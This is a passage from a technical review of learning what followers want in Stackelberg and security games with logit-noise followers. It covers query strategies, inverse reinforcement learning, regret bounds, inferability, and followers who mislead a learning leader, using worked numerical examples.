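Wu and colleagues recommend a simple method called PURE, in which the leader plays each of its m actions many times without randomising, counts the responses, and solves the convex problem. Pure commitments keep errors from growing. In the 9-and-1 game, a leader who observed responses only at p = 0.50 and p = 0.51 would have to extrapolate to p = 0 and p = 1, which could multiply an error in the measured log-odds about a hundredfold. Pure commitments also don't require followers to work out the leader's probabilities, and a shop can use them without constantly changing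 its prices.

PURE works badly when the follower is so precise that it almost always answers a pure commitment with the same action. When this happens, a variant called PURE-Exp mixes the commitment evenly with a random strategy and starts counting again. At λ = 10 in the 9-and-1 game, the follower answers Up with Left only once in 22,000 rounds. If the new mixture happened to play Up 62% of the time, the follower would play Left 8.3% of the time.

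In simulations with ten actions on each side, the error grew almost in proportion to either player's number of actions. With the same total number of observations, PURE's ten commitments gave much better estimates than 100, 1,000 or 10,000 random ones. PURE-Exp helped with precise followers, but its estimates also got worse as λ rose. The paper's abstract suggests that the method is robust beyond the exact logit rule, but the paper reports no test with followers who break that rule. The comparison of game sizes used ten million queries per game, which an online shop might manage but a coast guard could not.

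#### A dominated action that matters

Wu and colleagues use the game below to show why rarely chosen actions deserve attention. The leader picks the row, and the leader's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Bottom | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfectly rational follower always plays B, so the leader's best action is Bottom, which gives the leader 1.1. A leader learning from this follower's choices would never see A played and could not tell whether A gives the follower 0.9 or −100.

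At λ = 8, the follower plays A 31% of the time because doing so loses it only 0.1. Bottom then earns the leader 0.31 × (−99) + 0.69 × 1.1, or about −30, while Top earns about 32. The leader can calculate from the 31% that A is worse for the follower by ln(0.69/0.31)/8 = 0.1.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a robust leader should put some probability on Top, but the payoffs support always playing Top. The follower's choice doesn't depend on the leader's action in this game, so randomising gains nothing. Top is better whenever the follower plays A more than 0.1% of the time, which is the case for any λ below about 69. Even if the follower is perfectly rational, always playing Top lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.2.

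Learning the payoffs approximately doesn't always lead to a good plan, though. Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the "inducibility gap" σ. For each follower action, there is a largest margin by which the leader can make it better than every other action, and σ is the smallest of these margins. If the payoff errors add up to at most ε and σ is more than 5ε, the leader loses at most 6ε/(σ − 2ε). With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, this bound is a third of the payoff range. The proof covers a leader who plans for a perfectly rational follower, and it excludes games with dominated actions, including the one above, where σ is −0.1.

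### Choosing the next question

A leader who already has a rough estimate of what the follower wants can choose commitments that will improve it. Chen and colleagues do this with Fisher information, which measures how much an observation is expected to reveal about an unknown parameter. Their follower chooses from a continuous range, and the leader knows λ and the form of the follower's cost function, but not some of its coefficients. In each round, the leader estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, takes the action that would be most informative if the estimate were right, and observes the response.

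A one-dimensional version shows what this involves. Suppose the leader chooses u, the follower chooses y, and the follower's cost is qy²/2 + ruy, where the leader knows r but not q. The logit rule then makes y normally distributed around −ru/q with variance 1/(λq). The Fisher information about q is

λr²u²/q³ + 1/(2q²).

The information gained from an action u grows with the square of u, so the largest allowed action is the most informative. With q = 20, r = 16 and λ = 1, an action of 100 is about a hundred times as informative as an action of 10.

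Large actions may increase the leader's cost, however, so Chen and colleagues also propose a rule that minimises the leader's expected cost minus a bonus for information. The bonus shrinks over time and nearly disappears once successive estimates barely change. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values and, for quadratic costs, that the leader's actions converge to the best commitment. They don't prove a rate of convergence.

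In their simulations, 20 rounds of informative actions gave less variable estimates than 20 rounds of random ones. Over 100 rounds, a leader with the information bonus came close to the best commitment sooner than a leader who only minimised estimated cost, but both eventually came close. The second leader also learned because the follower's responses in this game are informative even when the leader doesn't choose actions in order to learn. Exploration should help more in games where the lowest-cost action reveals very little.

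In the example, the follower's average response is −ru/q, which doesn't depend on λ. Because the leader knows r, it can recover q in the right units even with a poor guess at λ. This is an exception, since the leader can usually infer only the product of λ and the payoffs from the follower's choices.

### Whole journeys

Many followers make a sequence of decisions, such as a driver crossing a city. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals behind such sequences. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy version, which applies the logit rule to whole paths:

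P(path) = exp(−θ·f(path)) / Z.

Here f(path) lists the features of a path, such as its total minutes and tolls, and θ lists the weight of each feature, already multiplied by λ. Z now sums over every possible path, and a computer can calculate ln Z junction by junction, as in the traffic models.

The derivative of ln Z with respect to a feature's weight is minus the feature's average value under the model. At the maximum-likelihood weights, the model's average minutes and tolls therefore equal the observed averages. Of the many distributions over paths with these averages, the model's has the highest entropy, which is why the method is called maximum entropy.

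Suppose drivers choose among three routes.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back roads | 30 | $0 | 35.4% |
| Ring road | 20 | $2 | 43.2% |
| Tunnel | 15 | $5 | 21.4% |

Let a be the weight per minute and b the weight per dollar. The log-odds of the ring road against the back roads are 0.2, so 10a − 2b = 0.2. For the tunnel against the back roads they are −0.5, so 15a − 5b = −0.5. The solution is a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. We can't separate λ from either weight, but it cancels from their ratio, a/b = 0.25. A minute is therefore worth 25 cents to these drivers, or 15 dollars an hour, and for many purposes this ratio is enough.

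#### Drivers cutting in

In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Song (2026) infers what drivers want when they cut into a small gap in the next lane. The data come from drone recordings of German motorways, and cut-ins make up 21.5% of the cases. Each driver either cuts in or stays, so Z is a sum of two terms rather than a sum over paths. The payoffs are weighted sums of features such as safety, comfort and efficiency. The table compares Song's models with an earlier one whose payoffs come from the physics of car-following. Precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted.

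| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
| Learned, basic features | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| Learned, with finer safety features | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Learned, with recent history | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Learned, with simulated physics | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

Always predicting "stay" would be right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of these models. Song reasonably replies that such a predictor would never warn anyone, and that finding a rare event means accepting false alarms. But the claimed elevenfold improvement in precision over the physics-based model is doubtful. If 21.5% of the test cases are cut-ins, a model can't catch 39% of them with a precision of 4.4%, because it would have to raise more alarms than there are test cases.

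The study provides even less evidence about drivers' goals. Song limited every weight to between −2 and 2, and in the basic model several of the weights presented as driver priorities equal exactly 2.000, so their size reflects the limit as much as the drivers. The training also weighted cut-ins by a factor between 1.5 and 5 to make the models more sensitive to them. In an ordinary likelihood, a factor of 5 alone would turn a true cut-in rate of 21.5% into a fitted rate of 58%. This weighting may suit a warning system, but it means the log-odds no longer measure payoff differences.

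The game itself also matters little. In the first three learned models, the payoff from cutting in doesn't depend on whether the other driver yields, so the other driver's response drops out of the calculation and each model is close to an ordinary logistic regression.

### When the error model is wrong

A wrong λ is harmless if the leader uses the same value for learning and for planning and has no other information about the payoffs. If the true λ is 8 and the leader assumes 4, the inferred payoff differences are twice their true size, but multiplying them by 4 gives the right predictions. The error matters when the leader already knows one of the payoffs.

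Suppose speeding saves a driver time worth 5 dollars, and the road authority wants to know how much the driver fears a fine. The driver speeds 73% of the time, so the log-odds of speeding are about 1. The authority considers doubling the fine, which it expects would double the fine's perceived cost to the driver.

| Assumed λ per dollar | Inferred cost of the fine | Predicted speeding after doubling |
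|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1.00 | 68% |
| 1 | $4.00 | 5% |
| 4 | $4.75 | almost 0% |

All three values of λ fit the original behaviour perfectly. An authority that assumed λ = 0.25 would conclude that fines hardly work, and one that assumed λ = 4 would expect them to eliminate speeding.

Even a correct average λ can mislead if λ varies between people. Suppose half of drivers have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 5, and all of them find one road cheaper than a second by 1 dollar and cheaper than a third by 2 dollars. When offered two roads at a time, 80.8% choose the first road over the second and 86.6% choose it over the third. An analyst who treats them as one driver and knows the 1-dollar gap will infer that the 2-dollar gap is only 1.30 dollars.

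Errors unrelated to payoffs distort the estimates more. A driver might always prefer the cheaper road but miss the turn 5% of the time. With λ = 1 per dollar, the logit rule implies that the other road costs 2.94 dollars more, whether the true difference is 50 cents or 50 dollars. Near-duplicate options also distort the estimates. If each door is listed as a separate option, burglars who divide their attacks equally between a warehouse with one door and a warehouse with ten will seem to value each of the ten doors less than the single door.

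Several groups have tested how much this matters for machines that learn goals from behaviour. In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, such as excessive optimism, and inferred their goals as if their errors were logit noise. The results were sometimes worse than keeping the initial guess. When the learner had a correct model of the bias, however, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Wu and colleagues found the same effect for noise, and both results depend heavily on having the right error model.

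Joey Hong and colleagues proved in 2022 that a small error in the model of behaviour can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goals. They also found conditions under which the error in the inferred goals grows only in proportion to the error in the model. One reason a small error can matter so much is that the inferred payoff difference between two actions is their log-odds divided by λ. If an analyst thinks an action has a probability of 0.01% when it is really 1%, the probability is off by less than one percentage point, but the inferred payoff difference is off by 4.6/λ.

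The most practical fix is to estimate λ first, from choices where the analyst already knows the payoffs. Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues reported in 2023 that fitting λ to each person's data improved the inferred goals even when the person's errors were systematic and didn't follow the logit rule. Overestimating λ was especially harmful, because a learner that assumes people are very precise treats every slip as strong evidence about what they want. A lower value is therefore safer when λ is uncertain.

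In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed handling near-duplicate paths by reducing each path's weight according to how many similar paths there are, so that ten versions of one route count roughly as one option. This deals with the ten doors, but someone has to decide which paths count as similar, just as someone has to choose the nests in nested logit.

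## Learning while playing: repeated and multi-stage games, 2015 onwards

A leader usually has to try some commitments that turn out badly to learn what a follower wants. If the follower's responses are real purchases or attacks, the leader bears the losses from these trials. Since about 2015, researchers have studied leaders who try to earn good payoffs while they are still learning.

### Regret, and why smooth payoffs help

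Researchers again use regret to measure how much a leader loses while learning. Regret is now the total payoff of the best fixed commitment over T rounds minus the leader's own total. In the 9-and-1 game at λ = 1, the best commitment is Up with probability 0.72, which earns 2.71 a round. A leader who always plays Up earns 2.42, so its regret grows by 0.29 a round and reaches 290 after 1,000 rounds. If a learning leader's regret grows only like √T, its average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, halving whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

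Learning is risky when the follower is perfectly rational because the leader's best commitment is right next to the point where the follower switches actions and the leader's payoff jumps. The follower switches when the leader plays Up with probability 0.5. The table shows the leader's payoff on either side of that point.

| Follower | Up with probability 0.49 | Up with probability 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
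| Softmax, λ = 1 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| Softmax, λ = 10 | 2.65 | 2.34 |
| Softmax, λ = 100 | 3.95 | 0.98 |
| Perfectly rational | 4.41 | 0.49 |

A leader who misjudges the boundary by 0.01 can lose almost 4 per round against the rational follower, but very little against the softmax follower at λ = 1.

In *Responding to Promises*, Vijeth Hebbar and Cédric Langbort state this smoothness as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast one quantity can change with another. If the leader changes the probability of each of its actions by at most δ, the changes in a softmax follower's choice probabilities add up to at most Lδ. L is 2λ times a number that depends on the follower's payoffs. In the 9-and-1 game that number is 1, so L = 2λ, and the leader's payoff changes by at most 9(1 + 2λ)δ.

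This bound is rather loose. At λ = 1 the bound is 27, but the steepest slope is about 6.7. At λ = 100 the bound is about 1,800, but the steepest slope is about 196. When λ is large, both the bound and the true slope near the boundary grow in proportion to λ, so a very precise softmax follower is nearly as difficult to work with as a rational one.

### A stream of different followers

In 2015, Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues studied security games in which a new best-responding follower, belonging to one of K types, arrives each round. The leader knows every type's payoffs but not which type will come next. The leader needs to consider only a finite list of commitments, the corners of the regions where the responses stay the same, and can choose among them with a method related to exponential weights. The list can be extremely long, and for softmax followers it can leave out the best commitment.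 In the 9-and-1 game, the corners are at probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, but the best commitment against a softmax follower with λ = 1 is 0.72.

Hebbar and Langbort avoid the list. Their leader keeps a count of how often each type has appeared. At the start, it also draws a random number for each type, between 0 and 2√(T/K), and adds these numbers to the counts. In each round it plays whichever commitment would have earned the most against followers in those proportions. If its payoffs lie between 0 and M, its expected regret is at most

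2M√(KT),

plus a small term for errors in computing each commitment. With six types and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is 490 after 10,000 rounds, or about 0.05 a round.

The random numbers protect the leader from an unlucky sequence of followers. Without them, two commitments could be almost tied, and each new follower could make the leader switch to the commitment that is wrong for the next follower. When the random numbers are spread over a range of about √T, one more follower rarely changes the decision. The leader loses at most M√(KT) in expectation from the remaining changes, and at most another M√(KT) because the random numbers distort the counts.

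This guarantee holds even if someone chooses the order of the types to hurt the leader, provided they choose it in advance. It also holds for best-responding followers, because the proof does not use smoothness. The softmax rule is needed only when followers have memories.

#### Followers who remember promises

In Hebbar and Langbort's model, each follower responds to an average of the leader's recent commitments instead of the current one alone. They give the example of a politician who makes a promise to each group of voters. The voters can't yet check the promise, so they also consider earlier promises.

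This makes experiments reduce the leader's payoff much more against a rational follower. Suppose the leader in the 9-and-1 game has been playing Up with probability 0.49, the follower averages the last ten commitments, and the leader tries 0.6 once. The average rises to 0.501, so the follower switches to Right and keeps playing it until the experiment drops out of its memory. This experiment lowers the leader's total payoff by about 39 over ten rounds. Against a softmax follower at λ = 1, it lowers the leader's payoff by only about 0.02 in each of the next nine rounds.

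The method for followers with memory attaches a random bonus to each of the leader's actions. In each round, the leader plays the commitment with the highest total of past payoffs and bonuses, calculating the past payoffs as if the followers had no memory. The bonuses are large enough that the commitment tends to change slowly, so the average commitment the followers remember stays close to the current one. By the Lipschitz bound, their responses are then close to what they would be without memory.

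If followers average the last B commitments equally, expected regret grows like √(BT). If they give each commitment γ times the weight of the one after it, expected regret grows like √(T/(1 − γ)). The bound is therefore about ten times larger for followers who remember 100 rounds than for followers who remember one. The leader needs to know only an upper limit on the average age of the remembered commitments, not exactly how followers weight them. Any other smooth response rule would work too.

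The bound's growth rate is more useful than its value. In the paper's simulations, each player has three actions, λ is 2, followers remember ten rounds, and the game lasts 200 rounds. The full formula then gives a bound of about 84,000. But the leader's payoffs all lie between 1 and 3, so regret can't exceed twice the number of rounds, or 400 in this case. The bound falls below that trivial limit only after about nine million rounds. Actual regret in the simulations was far below the bound. When Hebbar and Langbort drew the payoffs at random, regret was close to zero, so they built a harder game to test the method.

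They also suggest that the result gives the leader a reason to keep its promises. That seems too strong. The theorem shows that an honest leader can learn with low regret, but it doesn't compare this leader with one who makes a promise and then breaks it.

### What the leader sees after each round

All these guarantees assume that the leader finds out each follower's type at the end of the round. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyze the case where the leader does not, in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. Their leader faces n best-responding followers at once and knows the payoffs of each type, but not the fixed distribution that the types come from.

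Once the leader has seen a follower's type, it can calculate how that follower would have responded to every other commitment, so it never has to experiment. Seeing only the follower's action is much less informative, because several types may choose the same action and the leader learns nothing directly about the commitments it didn't try. For this case, Personnat and colleagues divide the leader's mixed strategies into regions where no type of any follower changes its response. The leader's expected payoff is linear inside each region and can jump between regions. The leader estimates each region's value optimistically and tries the region with the highest estimate.

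The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms. The leader has m actions and each follower has A.

| Result | Followers | Seen after each round | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Responding to Promises*, no memory | Softmax or best response, types in any order fixed in advance | Type | √(KT) |
| *Responding to Promises*, memory of B rounds | Softmax, types in any order fixed in advance | Type | √(BT) |
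| Personnat and colleagues | n best responders with independent random types | Types | √(min(m, nK) T) |
| Personnat and colleagues | n best responders with random types | Actions only | min(√(m nᵐKᵐA²ᵐ), Kⁿ) √T |

With three leader actions, six types and three actions per follower, the factor in front of √T is about 1.7 when the leader sees the types, however many followers there are. When the leader sees only actions, the factor is 6 for one follower but about 22,000 for ten. These are upper bounds, and the best known lower bound is the same in both cases, so a better algorithm may exist for a leader who sees only actions.

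In all four rows, the leader knows each type's payoffs beforehand. In 2026, Bollini and colleagues studied a single best-responding follower whose type and payoffs are both unknown.

Regret also doesn't measure computing time. Hebbar and Langbort's leader may have to solve 3⁶ = 729 linear programs in every round to choose a commitment against best-responding followers of six types with three actions each. For softmax followers, Hebbar and Langbort use a general-purpose optimiser.

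### When the follower has to work out the commitment

In the models so far, the follower knows the leader's mixed strategy, but real followers often have to estimate it. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) study a leader who plays the same mixed strategy every round while the follower responds to the action frequencies it has seen. They call the leader's resulting loss the inferability gap.

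Their main example is a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian at the roadside. The car's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Car proceeds | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

A rational pedestrian waits if the car stops more than half the time. If pedestrians knew the car's strategy, the car should stop just over half the time, which would give it a payoff of about 1 per meeting. But a pedestrian who has met the car only once and saw it proceed will cross the next time.

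The game is small enough to calculate what different stopping rates earn after a given number of observations.

| Car stops | Pedestrian knows the rate | After 1 observation | After 11 | After 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.98 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −1.08 |
| 62% | 0.76 | −0.68 | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| 75% | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The theoretically optimal plan still has a negative payoff after 101 observations. A car that stops more often gives up some payoff against a well-informed pedestrian but does much better against one who is still learning, because a less random strategy is easier to estimate and a stopping rate further from 50% leaves more room for error.

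For a softmax follower, Karabag and colleagues prove that the gap after k observations is at most

λ n √m ν / (4√k),

where m and n are the numbers of leader and follower actions, and each player's payoffs span a range of 1. The term ν measures how random the leader's strategy is. It is the square root of Σ x(1 − x), summed over the leader's action probabilities x, so it is zero for a leader who always does the same thing. The gap also disappears as λ approaches zero, because a follower who ignores payoffs doesn't need to know the leader's strategy.

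If each player has two actions, the leader plays both with equal probability and λ = 7.6, the bound is 3.8/√k, which falls below 0.1 after about 1,440 observations. For a rational follower, the bound doesn't involve λ and depends instead on how far the leader's strategy is from the nearest point where the follower would switch actions. Karabag and colleagues also give a game with a rational follower in which this slow progress is unavoidable. The best possible payoff in that game is 0.5, and every strategy that would come within 0.01 of it against a follower who knew the strategy loses at least another 0.01 in each of the first 254 rounds.

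Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for randomness when choosing the leader's strategy. In simulations, this improved the leader's payoff during the early rounds. When people interacted with a self-driving car in a driving simulator, the less random strategies again gave the car a higher payoff. The remedy suits leaders who want to be understood, but it would be a bad idea in most security games, where a predictable patrol is easy to avoid.

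### Followers with a reason to mislead

A follower who meets the same leader repeatedly may answer falsely now to get a better deal later. Suppose the leader in the 9-and-1 game uses binary search to find a rational follower's switching point. If the follower answers honestly, the leader learns the true value, 0.5, and the follower ends up with about 0.5 a round while the leader earns about 4.5.

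If the follower instead behaves as if it switches at 0.2, the leader settles on playing Up just under 20% of the time. The follower then plays Left and earns 0.8 a round, and the leader's payoff falls to 1.8. By lying during ten rounds of binary search, the follower earns only about 0.6 less than it would by answering honestly, and it makes up the loss within three more rounds. It is in effect imitating a follower with different payoffs, since one who earned 0.25 instead of 1 for playing Left against Down would honestly switch at 0.2. Jiarui Gan and colleagues studied this kind of imitation in 2019.

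#### Learning slowly on purpose

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose a simple countermeasure, which is for the leader to react late. Their follower values a payoff one round later at γ times a payoff now. If the leader ignores every response for D rounds and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a lie can bring the follower future gains worth at most

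ε = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

The follower will therefore never choose an action that gives up more than ε of today's payoff. By the paper's formula, a delay of 70 rounds brings ε below 0.01 when γ = 0.9, but a very patient follower requires a much longer delay, 922 rounds when γ = 0.99.

The remaining lies are small, but they can still do harm near a boundary, where the follower gives up almost nothing by choosing the wrong action and the leader's payoff may jump. The leader's algorithm therefore has to tolerate wrong answers near boundaries, even if every error is in the harmful direction. Haghtalab and colleagues note that earlier security-game methods built for noisy attackers lack this robustness. A softmax follower's mistakes, in contrast, average out over time.

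For security games, they designed an algorithm called Clinch. It keeps a lower limit on how much protection each target needs. In each step it tries a plan near the middle of those still possible, and the attacker's choice of target shows that this target needs at least about as much protection as it had. With exact answers, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets n, compared with n³ for the best earlier method. Against patient attackers, regret is of the order of

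n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)),

apart from further logarithms. The delay only adds to the regret here because Clinch collects its answers in batches. A cruder approach is to run D copies of an algorithm in turn, so that each copy waits D rounds for its next move, but this can multiply the regret by D. If the leader doesn't know γ, it can run several versions with different guesses, at a higher cost.

These followers are almost rational, but delay should also work against a patient softmax follower. The follower would apply the logit rule to each action's current payoff plus its discounted future payoff, and this discounted term could differ between actions by at most ε. The log-odds between two actions would therefore shift by at most λε, which is 0.076 for λ = 7.6 and ε = 0.01.

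#### Imitating a different λ

An attacker can also mislead a defender about how rational attackers are. In the 9-and-1 game, a rational follower gains by appearing less rational than it is. A leader who believes that λ = 0.5 always plays Up, so the follower answers Right and earns 1, and the leader gets nothing. If the leader believed that λ = 10, it would play Up 41% of the time. The follower would then play Left and earn only 0.59, and the leader would get 3.69.

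*Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha) considers a defender who knows the attackers' payoffs and fits one λ to all past attacks. Most attackers follow the logit rule, but one is rational and deliberately attacks the wrong targets while the defender is collecting data. Because the fitted λ matches the average attacker payoff in the data, extra attacks on poor targets lower λ, while extra attacks on the best target raise it.

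For example, suppose one target is worth 1 to attackers and another is worth 0, and the honest attackers have λ = 1, so they choose the better target 73% of the time. If the deceiver adds one attack for every four honest ones and always picks the worse target, the share falls to 58% and the defender estimates λ at 0.34. If the deceiver always picks the better target, the estimate is 1.29. The deceiver can also produce any estimate in between.

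The proposed defence works backwards from the fitted λ to the true one. The defender guesses a true λ, calculates how a rational deceiver would distort the data, and compares the resulting λ with the fitted one. The distorted λ never falls when the true λ rises, so the defender can use binary search to find the range of true values consistent with the fitted λ. Because small samples add random variation, the defender repeats the search with many simulated samples and keeps the widest range. The defender then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result over this range, while also allowing for the rational attacker.

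Butler and colleagues tested this on randomly generated games, with 50 honest attacks against each of five patrol plans. A defender who ignored the deception lost more as the share of false attacks grew. With the countermeasure, the defender's payoff fell much more slowly. The attacker's payoff also fell as the attacker controlled more of the data, because the defender then planned mainly for a rational attacker.

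This works well in simulation, but the defender has to know what fraction of the attacks are false, and a real defender rarely would. The deceiver also assumes that the defender is naive. A deceiver who expected the countermeasure might distort the data differently, and the defender would then be using the binary search to look for the wrong pattern.

### Games with states

In many situations, a choice affects later options as well as the immediate payoff. For example, a delivery company that accepts a low-paying contract this week has fewer vans free next week. Researchers model this as a game that moves between states. In each state, both players act and receive payoffs, and their actions determine the probabilities of the next state. The leader announces a policy, which is a rule for how to act in each state, and the follower responds with its own policy.

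#### The follower's policy

The softmax policy comes from the same trade-off between payoff and entropy as in a single choice. Suppose the follower maximises its total payoff plus, at every step, the entropy of its choice divided by λ. The last step is a single choice, so the follower uses the logit rule, and the highest value it can reach from state s is V(s) = ln(Z)/λ.

One step earlier, the follower can treat the value of the next state as part of the payoff. Let r(s, b) be the immediate payoff from action b, averaged over what the leader's policy will do, and let γ be the weight that the follower puts on the next step. The calculation for every step is then

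Q(s, b) = r(s, b) + γ × (average V of the next state),

V(s) = ln(Σ exp(λQ(s, b))) / λ,

P(b in state s) = exp(λ(Q(s, b) − V(s))).

The last line is the logit rule again, because Z equals exp(λV).

Suppose a driver with λ = 5 can leave a motorway now for a payoff of 0.5, or stay on for 0.2 and then choose between exits worth 0.6 and 0. The value of that later choice is ln(exp(3) + 1)/5 = 0.61. A short-sighted driver, with γ = 0, compares 0.5 with 0.2 and leaves now 82% of the time. A driver with γ = 1 compares 0.5 with 0.81 and stays on 82% of the time.

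McKelvey and Palfrey's agent model uses the later choice's average payoff of 0.57 instead of the soft maximum, so the driver would stay on about 80% of the time.

#### Learning without seeing the follower's payoffs

In *Actions Speak What You Want*, Siyu Chen, Mengdi Wang and Zhuoran Yang combine this follower with a leader who has to learn almost everything about the game. The leader observes the states, both players' actions and its own payoffs, but not the follower's payoffs. It knows λ. The game has T episodes of H steps each. In the simplest case, payoffs and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the situation, and the follower is short-sighted. Before each episode, the leader does four things.

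1. It finds the follower payoffs that make the observed actions most likely, and keeps every other set of payoffs that fits nearly as well.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates its own future payoffs by regression, and adds a bonus for situations it has rarely seen.
3. It chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable of the remaining follower models.
4. It announces this policy, plays the episode and adds the results to its data.

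The optimism in steps 2 and 3 makes the leader explore. If the favourable model is right, the policy earns a high reward. If it's wrong, the follower will behave differently from what the model predicts, and the new data will help rule the model out.

The leader's regret, apart from constants and logarithms inside the terms, is at most of the order of

H²d√(dT) + (1 + λB) H²d√T + exp(4λB) (1 + λB)³ H²d² log T,

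where B bounds how far Q(s, b) can be from V(s).

The first term comes from the leader's uncertainty about its own payoffs and about how states change. The other two come from errors in the follower model. The second arises because a small error in the leader's estimate of the follower's payoff differences shifts the predicted choice probabilities by a roughly proportional amount. The third comes from the curvature of the logit rule, whose effect depends on the square of that error. Squared errors shrink faster as data accumulate, so this term grows only with log T.

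However, the third term also contains an exponential in λ, because the leader rarely sees a precise follower choose a bad action. At λ = 2 and B = 1, with a single feature, the formula's third term exceeds the second until T reaches about 500 billion episodes. The omitted constants could change this figure a lot, but √T growth is a poor guide to the early episodes.

Searching over all the plausible follower models in step 3 is also slow. Chen, Wang and Yang give a faster version that uses only the best-fitting model and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It has the same √T growth, but the second term is also multiplied by exp(4λB).

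They also treat a leader who can't experiment and has only old records. This leader instead chooses the policy with the best worst case among the models that fit the records. As with patrol records, the guarantee requires data from varied policies.

#### Followers who plan ahead

A far-sighted follower is harder to learn about. If the follower is a driver who stays on the motorway, the leader can't tell whether the driver likes that stretch of road or expects a good exit later. The leader therefore has to estimate the follower's payoffs and the transition probabilities together.

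Adding 1 to the payoff of every action in one state doesn't change a short-sighted follower's choices, but it makes a follower who plans ahead more likely to choose actions that lead to that state. To make the payoffs identifiable, Chen, Wang and Yang assume that the leader knows some weighted total of the follower's payoffs across actions, for example that the payoffs always average 0.5. They acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive.

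Regret still grows like √T, and the main terms grow only polynomially with λ and the number of steps. But the log T term now grows exponentially with the number of steps as well as λ, so a long game with a precise follower needs far more data before the √T rate dominates.

The paper proves these results and reports no experiments. For far-sighted followers, the leader has to search over every plausible model and every policy at once, and the paper gives no efficient way to do this. The theorem therefore shows that the leader would eventually have enough data, but not that a computer could use it in a large game.
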